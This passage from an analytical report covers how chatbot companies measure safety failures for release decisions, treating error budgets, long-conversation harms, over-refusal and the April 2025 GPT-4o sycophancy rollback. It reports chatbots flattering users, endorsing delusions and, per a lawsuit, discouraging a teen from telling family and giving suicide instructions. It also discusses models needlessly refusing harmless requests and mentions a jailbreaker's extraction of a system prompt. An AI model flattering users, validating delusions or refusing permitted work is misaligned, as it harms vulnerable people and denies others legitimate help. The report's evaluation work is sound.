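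| Shelby | A tolerance for wrong answers, which each firm sets | Hypothetical examples only |

None of the four has published results from a company that set such a budget and acted on it. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 public deployments of agents, and all fell in the lowest of their five maturity levels, while budget-controlled autonomy belongs to the highest. This is weak evidence that nobody uses such budgets, because the scoring treats undisclosed practices as absent and the low scores mainly reflect a lack of monitoring for interactions between agents. A more basic obstacle is that failures can go undetected. No alert fired in 19 of Bajaj's 36 incidents from public records, so these failures would not have counted against a budget until someone discovered them by other means.

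### What a strict limit costs to check

A company that sets a very low limit also has to check that it is meeting it. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 replies, and the company grades a random sample and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one in 10,000, the company would have to grade about 30,000 replies.

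| Limit | Graded replies needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

At two minutes per reply, grading 30,000 replies would take one person 1,000 hours. A judge model would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, people would still have to check about 300 false alarms. A sample of 30,000 is enough only if it contains no failures. With one failure, the company needs about 47,000 replies to support the same claim. A model that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 replies without a failure.

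The sample must also come from the kind of conversation the limit covers. Verifying a limit of one failure in 10,000 conversations about self-harm takes 30,000 such conversations. These are much harder to collect before release than after, when any failures have already reached users.

Before release, companies usually rely on much smaller sets of test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on such a set should change estimates of a model's failure rate. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean replies are strong evidence for the lower rate. If it is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, they lower the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%. A single harmful reply among the 520 would nearly double those odds.

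This supports acting on single cases when failures are rare and severe, since one confirmed failure is then much stronger evidence than a clean test. Kaur also shows that larger test sets soon become impractical. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean replies would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Skilled testers can do better if their methods usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against safe ones. With Kaur's illustrative success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

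Repeating prompts also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For about 7.5% of prompts, the verdict based on one reply differed from the majority verdict across the 20. The majority is a lenient standard, since a prompt that drew 8 harmful replies out of 20 would count as safe. For severe types of harm, Song's requirement that every attempt succeed makes more sense.

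### No worse than before

Because strict limits are hard to verify or justify, companies may prefer to require that a new version be no worse than the old one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) addresses a similar problem by comparing most systems with a reference model, since a figure such as 5% unsafe responses does not by itself show whether a system's risk is high or low.

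AILuminate has one absolute grade. A system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses break the rules, which no system had achieved when MLCommons published the benchmark. The other grades are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference system's rate, and "Very Good" means half or less. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the same grades. Comparing systems helps when a judge is too strict, because it will be too strict with both. But a bad system can still earn a good relative grade. If the reference breaks the rules 10% of the time, a system that does so 5% of the time is "Very Good."

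Small comparisons can also miss large changes. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested models with and without added instructions for adapting to the user's state. Human raters found 6 serious safety failures in 72 cases with the instructions and 1 in 72 without them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), and the report rightly doesn't claim an effect. But a company that blocked releases only for statistically significant increases in failures would have released the version with six times as many.

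Drug regulators reverse the burden of proof with a non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. In *PresenceBench*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer failures to 15.7 points more, so the new version would have failed such a test with any reasonable margin. Passing takes a lot of data, though. If two versions both fail 0.2% of the time, an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most 10% worse requires roughly 600,000 graded replies from each.

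Even perfect measurement would not prevent a slow decline. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and allows each version's failure rate to be up to 10% higher than the last one's. A failure rate of 0.2% could reach 0.29% after four releases and 0.63% after twelve, more than triple the original rate, even though every release passed.

Drug researchers call this "bio-creep," and Feng and colleagues simulated it for medical software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, the software became significantly worse on both measures than the original.

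Comparing every update with the original version would stop the software from falling far below its starting point, but it would let later versions lose everything gained since. This policy did worst in another simulation, where the updates improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control, but the looser comparison with the latest version gave better average performance in that simulation. The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, whereas a chatbot's users and their questions keep changing.

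A company could combine an absolute ceiling on failures with a comparison against its best earlier version. The ceiling limits total harm, and the comparison prevents the company from using leftover budget to justify a worse model. The company would have to keep old versions running and retest them alongside each new one, on current questions and with the same graders. Old scores are not enough, because the best score on record may be due to chance.

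## Harms that build up over conversations

An error budget counts each failure as a separate event. Some of the harm that chatbots do, called trajectory-level harm, arises over a long conversation or many conversations and may not be visible in any single reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked Anthropic's Claude what to write to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and sent the drafts almost unchanged. A grader would pass nearly any one of those drafts, but some users who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me."

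### What a count of replies hides

Even failures that a grader can see in one reply are hard to add up sensibly. If a model fails in 0.01% of its replies and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Replies in the conversation | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% |

At the same failure rate per reply, someone who talks to the chatbot for hours a day will probably encounter a failure before long, while someone who asks a few questions a week runs almost no risk.

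Failures in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. If failures came in runs of ten and the average rate stayed at 0.01% of replies, only about 0.5% of 500-reply conversations would contain any failures, but each of those would contain ten.

Suppose a service gives 10,000 people a million replies in a week, with a budget of 100 failures. The budget is used up whether 100 people get one bad reply each or one person gets all 100, even though that one person may have had a delusion confirmed 100 times. Counting affected users instead of replies is worse, because the second case then looks 100 times better than the first. A company would need to count the people who had several failures in a week as well as the people who had any.

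Google's engineers faced a version of this problem with ordinary outages. In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) found that the most active users of Google's office software were often 1,000 times as active as the least active, so a count of requests mostly reflected the experience of heavy users. The count also didn't show how failures clustered. Ten seconds of poor service every hour adds up to six hours a quarter, the same as one six-hour outage, but people can work around only the brief interruptions. Hauer and colleagues instead measured the minutes of good and bad service for each user and calculated availability over many lengths of time.

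A chatbot company could copy both ideas, with some care about the first. Giving extra weight to heavy users is a bias to remove for an email service, but a chatbot's heavy users may be the people most at risk. Harm from a chatbot can also carry over from one conversation to the next. A user who comes to believe on Monday that their family is spying on them brings that belief to the chatbot on Tuesday, whereas a user who gets back into their email after an outage is roughly where they were before.

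### Safeguards in long conversations

The failure rate per reply can also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A per-reply count would record this conversation as many successes and one failure.

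The acknowledgment followed a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that OpenAI is responsible for his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that he had signed up for help with schoolwork and later talked with ChatGPT about suicide. They write that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions.

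A California court has since coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families do not yet know whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

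*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conversation length affects harmful behavior by chatbots. The researchers took transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and replayed sections of up to 20 messages to other models. The model under test replied to each of the user's messages, and a judge model checked each reply for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion. When the researchers included 350 earlier messages before the section, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and professions of love or friendship by about 6, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

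As with OpenAI's tests of hard cases, the researchers chose sections that an earlier model had handled badly, which raises the rates and makes newer models look better by comparison. In the relevant sections, 86.2% of replies in the original transcripts were delusional, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies. But when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, only 50.3% of its replies were delusional, so the drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is the fairer measure of progress.

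Replaying transcripts is also limited because the new model's replies never feed into the next turn, so the user in the transcript keeps responding to the old chatbot. The test shows that a long history can make a reply worse, but not whether better replies on the first day would have kept the conversation from going wrong.

A company could easily miss a failure rate that rises over the course of a conversation. Suppose the rate is 0.01% for the first 250 replies and 0.05% after that. The chance of at least one failure in 500 replies is then 14%, compared with 4.9% if the rate had stayed at 0.01%. But if only 1% of the service's replies come that late in a conversation, the overall rate rises from 0.01% to just 0.0104%, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation. The company can fairly easily catch the problem by reporting late replies separately and testing new versions with long conversation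 histories already in place.

That remedy does not help when the individual replies are unobjectionable. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot restated what the user had just said in 36.3% of its messages, which is often sensible to do. It described the user or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%. One such remark might be harmless, or even deserved, but these users received thousands.

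The study also found that when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic. All 19 participants had reported harm and many came from a support group, so how common these patterns are among people who were not harmed cannot be determined from the logs.

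### How many people are affected

OpenAI had no indicator for this kind of harm when users began to report it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. This count does not show how common such crises are.

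OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for the whole service. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
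| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures count users who show signs of distress, not failures by ChatGPT, which may have answered many of them well. OpenAI reported a 65–80% reduction for its October update, but without the starting rates, nobody outside the company can work out how many bad replies remain. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect, that small changes in method can shift the estimates a lot, and that the categories overlap. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes implicit signs, while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

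Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, and far fewer could be in crisis in any one week.

The weekly figure also doesn't show how long each person's problems last. If the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would still be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%. The published number is consistent with both cases, even though the first would call for intensive help for a small group and the second for a change to the product.

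Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of them. In some severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI counted users by their condition during a week rather than conversations by the chatbot's conduct. Risk also varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A company's average would therefore improve if its users did more programming, even if its chatbot behaved no differently in conversations about relationships.

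In most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues found, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. They expect repeated instances to compound over a person's life, but they could not check this because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts.

### Why heavy use does not show cause

The best-known study to follow chatbot users over time is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), which made nine groups. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

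Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the day.

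The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, and lonely people may simply talk more. Jason Phang of OpenAI, who worked on the research, called the findings "correlations from a preliminary study" in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

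Heavy use can be a misleading sign of harm, because heavy users can be distressed more often than other users even when the chatbot has harmed nobody. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 users are in distress for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and that 20% of the distressed users and 5% of everyone else are heavy users. Of the 6,500 heavy users, 2,000 (31%) are in distress, more than three times the 8.6% rate among the remaining users.

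Following the same people for longer can reveal changes in their behavior without showing what caused them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. The emotional content of most users' conversations stayed steady or declined, but it increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model had caused the increase or whether it came from something in those users' lives, such as a divorce or job loss.

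To decide on a rollback, though, a company needs to know whether the new version causes more distress than the old one, not whether chatbots cause distress in general. If it assigns users to versions at random, both groups should have about the same share of people who are lonely or going through a divorce, so a lasting difference in distress between the groups is good evidence that the versions caused it. Companies already run trials like this to find out which version people prefer. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a reasonable standard, but people who volunteer for such a study may differ from those most at risk.

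### Choosing a unit of count

No single unit of measurement captures every kind of harm, and measuring harms that build up slowly requires a company to know more about its users.

| Unit | What it catches | Privacy cost | Time to show a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | A single bad answer | A grader sees one exchange | Hours |
| Conversation | Escalation within one chat | A grader sees the whole chat | Days |
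| User-week (one person's use over one week) | Harm spread over several chats | The company links a person's chats | A week or more |
| Heavy users as a separate group | Harm that the average dilutes | The company ranks people by use and follows a small group | Weeks to months |
| Time to first serious failure | Safeguards that weaken with length | A grader sees whole chats, in order | As long as the chats last, or sooner with replayed ones |

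Conversations vary enormously in length, which complicates counting failures by conversation instead of by reply. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm, the median conversation had 14 messages and the mean was about 82. If a company marks a conversation as failed whenever a judge model flags any message in it, long conversations will fail too often. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages would flag 1.4% of harmless 14-message conversations and 39% of harmless 500-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own classifiers and adjust for it in a separate analysis.

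The choice of unit can also change what a published number means. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but it did not define the unit. If 95% of conversations were free of failures, the result is fairly good for hard cases. But a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one failure if the figure means that 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent.

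Time to first serious failure deals with length directly. Medical researchers use the same method, called survival analysis, to study how long patients live after treatment. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies it to conversations with models that handle both images and text. A conversation "fails" at the first turn whose safety score drops below a set level, and one that is still safe after ten turns counts as safe up to that point, with its later fate unknown. The estimated share of conversations that remain safe after turn t is

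S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every turn i up to t

where nᵢ is the number of conversations that reached turn i without a failure, and dᵢ is the number that failed there. Suppose 1,000 conversations begin, 900 end safely before the hundredth reply, and two of the remaining 100 fail at that reply. Only 0.2% of all conversations failed, but the formula gives a 2% risk for a conversation that lasts that long. A company could set an objective for that second figure.

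Researchers have so far used this method on short conversations. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) tested how long models stay consistent under adversarial pressure. The riskiest quarter of conversations lasted a median of about four rounds before failing, and the low-risk ones nearly eight or more, close to the maximum the tests allowed. The method also assumes that the point at which a conversation ends is unrelated to how risky it was becoming. This is doubtful, because Moore and colleagues found that romantic talk goes with longer conversations. A user might also leave because the chatbot has upset them, and the formula would count that conversation as safe.

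Counting by user-week catches harm that spans several chats and lets a company look for people who experience repeated failures. Measuring heavy users separately also helps, because their problems barely affect the average. In Phang and colleagues' data, most heavy users almost never triggered a typical classifier for emotional content, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. The company should define heavy users by how much they used the chatbot before the release. Otherwise, a more engaging version could turn many contented users into heavy users, which would lower the group's rate of distress.

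Both counts require the company to link each person's conversations. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion on privacy by having software label each conversation and storing only the labels with an internal user identifier, so no human read the text. This is much better than keeping transcripts for staff to read, but a record that someone has shown signs of psychosis is sensitive even without the transcript. Relying on users to report problems would avoid the intrusion, but it would miss much of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with greater potential for distortion more favorably than average.

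OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations to prevent harm as it develops, so it may answer a request more carefully even if the request looks innocent on its own. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

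In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries raised the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so an error in a summary could affect a person's later conversations. The summaries do not yet cover delusions or emotional dependence, where the harm is most likely to be spread over many harmless-looking replies.

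A large company has enough users to detect small changes in a weekly count. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, that the old version causes a tenth of those cases, and that the new version causes twice as many as the old one, so the overall rate rises to 0.077%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 2.4 million users on each version, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. But if the harm takes a month to develop, a canary release that lasts a few days will miss it, however many users it includes.

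A sensible arrangement would count harms per reply for quick rollback decisions, with a separate limit for replies late in long conversations, and per user-week for a slower review of each version. By the time the weekly count rises, the company may have released two more versions and be unable to tell which one caused the increase. To find out, it would have to keep some randomly chosen users on an older version for months, and those users would miss any safety improvements made in the meantime.

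## Harmfulness, over-refusal and engagement in one release decision

A company that measures its chatbot's behavior in several ways has to make a single decision about whether to release each new version, even though the measurements often conflict. One version may give fewer harmful replies but refuse more requests it should have answered. Another may bring people back more often, partly because it flatters them.

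### Weighted sums and ceilings

Suppose 0.10% of the current version's replies are harmful and it wrongly refuses 4% of legitimate requests. The company has two candidates to replace it. It has tried both on a small group of users and measured daily return, meaning how likely people are to come back each day.

| Version | Harmful replies | Legitimate requests refused | Change in daily return |
|---|---|---|---|
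| Current | 0.10% | 4% | – |
| Candidate X | 0.14% | 2% | up 1.5% |
| Candidate Y | 0.08% | 6% | down 1% |

The company could choose by weighted sum, adding 1 point for every 1% gain in daily return, subtracting 0.25 points for every extra percentage point of wrongly refused requests, and subtracting 1 point for every extra 0.04 percentage points of harmful replies. Candidate X then scores 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, and Y scores −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1. The company would release X, which gives 40% more harmful replies than the version it replaces.

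With these weights, a 1% gain in daily return offsets 400 extra harmful replies per million. Few companies would defend that trade in public, but it is easy to overlook in a formula. Raising the penalty for harm doesn't remove the problem. If the company tripled it, X would score −1 and fail, but a version with the same failure rates and a 3% gain in daily return would score 0.5 and pass.

The alternative is to set ceilings, say 0.12% for harmful replies and 5% for wrongly refused requests, and to pick the most useful version that stays within both. X exceeds the first ceiling and Y exceeds the second, so the company releases neither, however much people like X. The company needs both ceilings because a model that refused everything would meet a limit on harm alone.

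In mathematical terms, the company maximizes usefulness U subject to H ≤ 0.12% and R ≤ 5%, where H is the share of harmful replies and R is the share of legitimate requests refused. A standard way to solve such a problem is to maximize

U − λ(H − 0.12%) − μ(R − 5%)

and to keep raising the penalties λ and μ while the model exceeds a limit. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, mention a training method of this kind, Safe-RLHF, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The formula looks like a weighted sum, but the company chooses a different part of it. With a weighted sum, it fixes the penalty and accepts however much harm results. With a ceiling, it fixes the amount of harm and raises the penalty as far as necessary.

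Ceilings have drawbacks too. A version with 0.121% harmful replies fails even if it gives far better medical answers than any earlier version, whereas a weighted sum would count that improvement in its favor. Ceilings also let a candidate get somewhat worse as long as it stays under them, so the company would still need to compare each candidate with the best earlier version.

Measurement is a bigger difficulty. The company would have to grade about 195,000 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting that X's harmful-reply rate of 0.14% is above the 0.12% ceiling, with a 5% risk of failing a version exactly at the ceiling. With the same error rates, it would need to grade replies to only about 3,100 legitimate requests to detect that Y's refusal rate of 6% is above the 5% ceiling. A company that graded 10,000 of each would usually stop Y and usually miss X, so in practice its rules would be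 stricter about refusals than about harm.

Ceilings also cover only measured harms. If the company picks the passing version with the highest daily return, it will tend to favor any unmeasured behavior that brings people back. Return visits are partly a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, which is how an OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries the company treats them, but people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. It would be safer to maximize how often the chatbot solves the user's problem, though that is harder to measure.

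### Whether less harm means more refusals

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that reducing harm doesn't always cause more needless refusals, though individual releases still often improve one and worsen the other. If every reduction in harm caused more needless refusals, a company might find that no version could meet both ceilings.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, using more than 7 million pairs of prompts and replies. Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, or practically zero. On one of the four benchmarks, some of the results were:

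| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so refusing a lot does not make a model safe. But comparing models from different developers can't show whether one developer could reduce harm in its own model without causing more refusals.

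The averages also hide differences in refusal rates between groups. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to engage with a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish. A company with a 5% ceiling on refusals would need to check the rate for separate groups as well as the average.

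The trade-off is easy to produce within a single model. *OPIUM* (2026) describes using "steering", or altering a model's internal activity as it writes, to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse more. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests it answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. More selective steering brought these figures to 27.5% and 61.3%. Both were better than in the original model, but each improvement amounts to only 16 prompts out of about 320, and most of the safety gain from ordinary steering was lost. Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.0% of harmless requests in full under selective steering, barely more than the 39.0% under ordinary steering.

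The *OPIUM* results also show that a ceiling on refusals must define exactly what counts as a refusal. The graders separated outright refusals from safe partial answers. With the selective technique, Qwen refused 5.7% of harmless requests outright but gave less than a full answer to 38.7%, so it would slightly exceed a 5% ceiling on outright refusals and far exceed one that also counted partial answers.

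The trade-off comes partly from how developers teach models to refuse. They usually train models on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained this way learns to react to every cue these requests share, including harmless wording. They report a better balance when the training accounts for these cues.

OpenAI tried a different remedy, which was to judge the reply instead of the request. Its earlier model o3 had given detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded more sinister, although both versions asked for the same information. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored each reply to a sensitive request from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplied the two:

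reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of zero, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. The model can still score well by declining the dangerous part of a request and offering something useful instead. Helpfulness can make up for a smaller loss of safety. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is higher than the score of a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.6.

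To test this approach, the team trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new reward and one with conventional refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the second, and found the first more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. In automated grading, the first model failed slightly more often on malicious requests, though the team thinks the additional failures were mostly less severe. GPT-5 beat o3 by a wider margin, but they differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is good evidence that a company can make a model much more helpful on sensitive topics without making it less safe overall.

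More recent results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessors at both handling harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The card's own tests on biology, restated here as failure rates, show a less consistent pattern:

| Model | Unsafe replies, severe requests | Unsafe replies, dual-use requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
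| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

Every failure rate fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far less than GPT-5.5 and was somewhat less safe. Astra was much safer than Sol but refused twice as many harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 1% for Sol to 4.7% for Astra. Astra also refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol.

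A rule that no measure may get worse would have blocked Astra, even though Astra nearly eliminated unsafe replies to the most severe biology requests. Under a 5% ceiling on refusals, it would have passed both tests, though only narrowly in SecureBio's. This is a good argument for letting a company move closer to a ceiling in exchange for a large reduction in harm, but not for a rise in engagement.

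In March 2026, OpenAI responded to user feedback by promising fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and VentureBeat reported that refusals fell significantly. The same model did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI did not say that one change caused the other, but a team would expect this pattern if it had relaxed refusals too broadly.

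### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh users' enthusiasm for a new version of GPT-4o against its own testers' unease, and it chose wrongly.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI trains on several signals with different weights, user approval could outweigh the signal that discouraged flattery. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

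Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* that engineers made many versions of the update and picked the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these by giving different versions to different users. A version that employees called HH performed best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good.

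Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and the testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

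OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage in the meantime.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes the change in wording using prompts that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The old prompt contained an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe", and the new one contained an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that such an instruction might teach a model to avoid flattery only where it would be obvious. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *GPT-5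 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's replies less than changes in post-training do.

The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Some of the service's 500 million weekly users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI's account and the newspaper's agree on the sequence of events and on the main cause, which was giving too much weight to what users liked. They differ on how much OpenAI knew before the release.

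OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The newspaper reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the warning was much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

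The accounts also put different emphasis on engagement. OpenAI says it checks "usage patterns" in A/B tests, along with ratings and preferences, but attributes the decision to positive signals from users in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and that HH raised the daily rate. Their report makes the decision look more like the weighted sum that passed candidate X, though neither account describes a formula.

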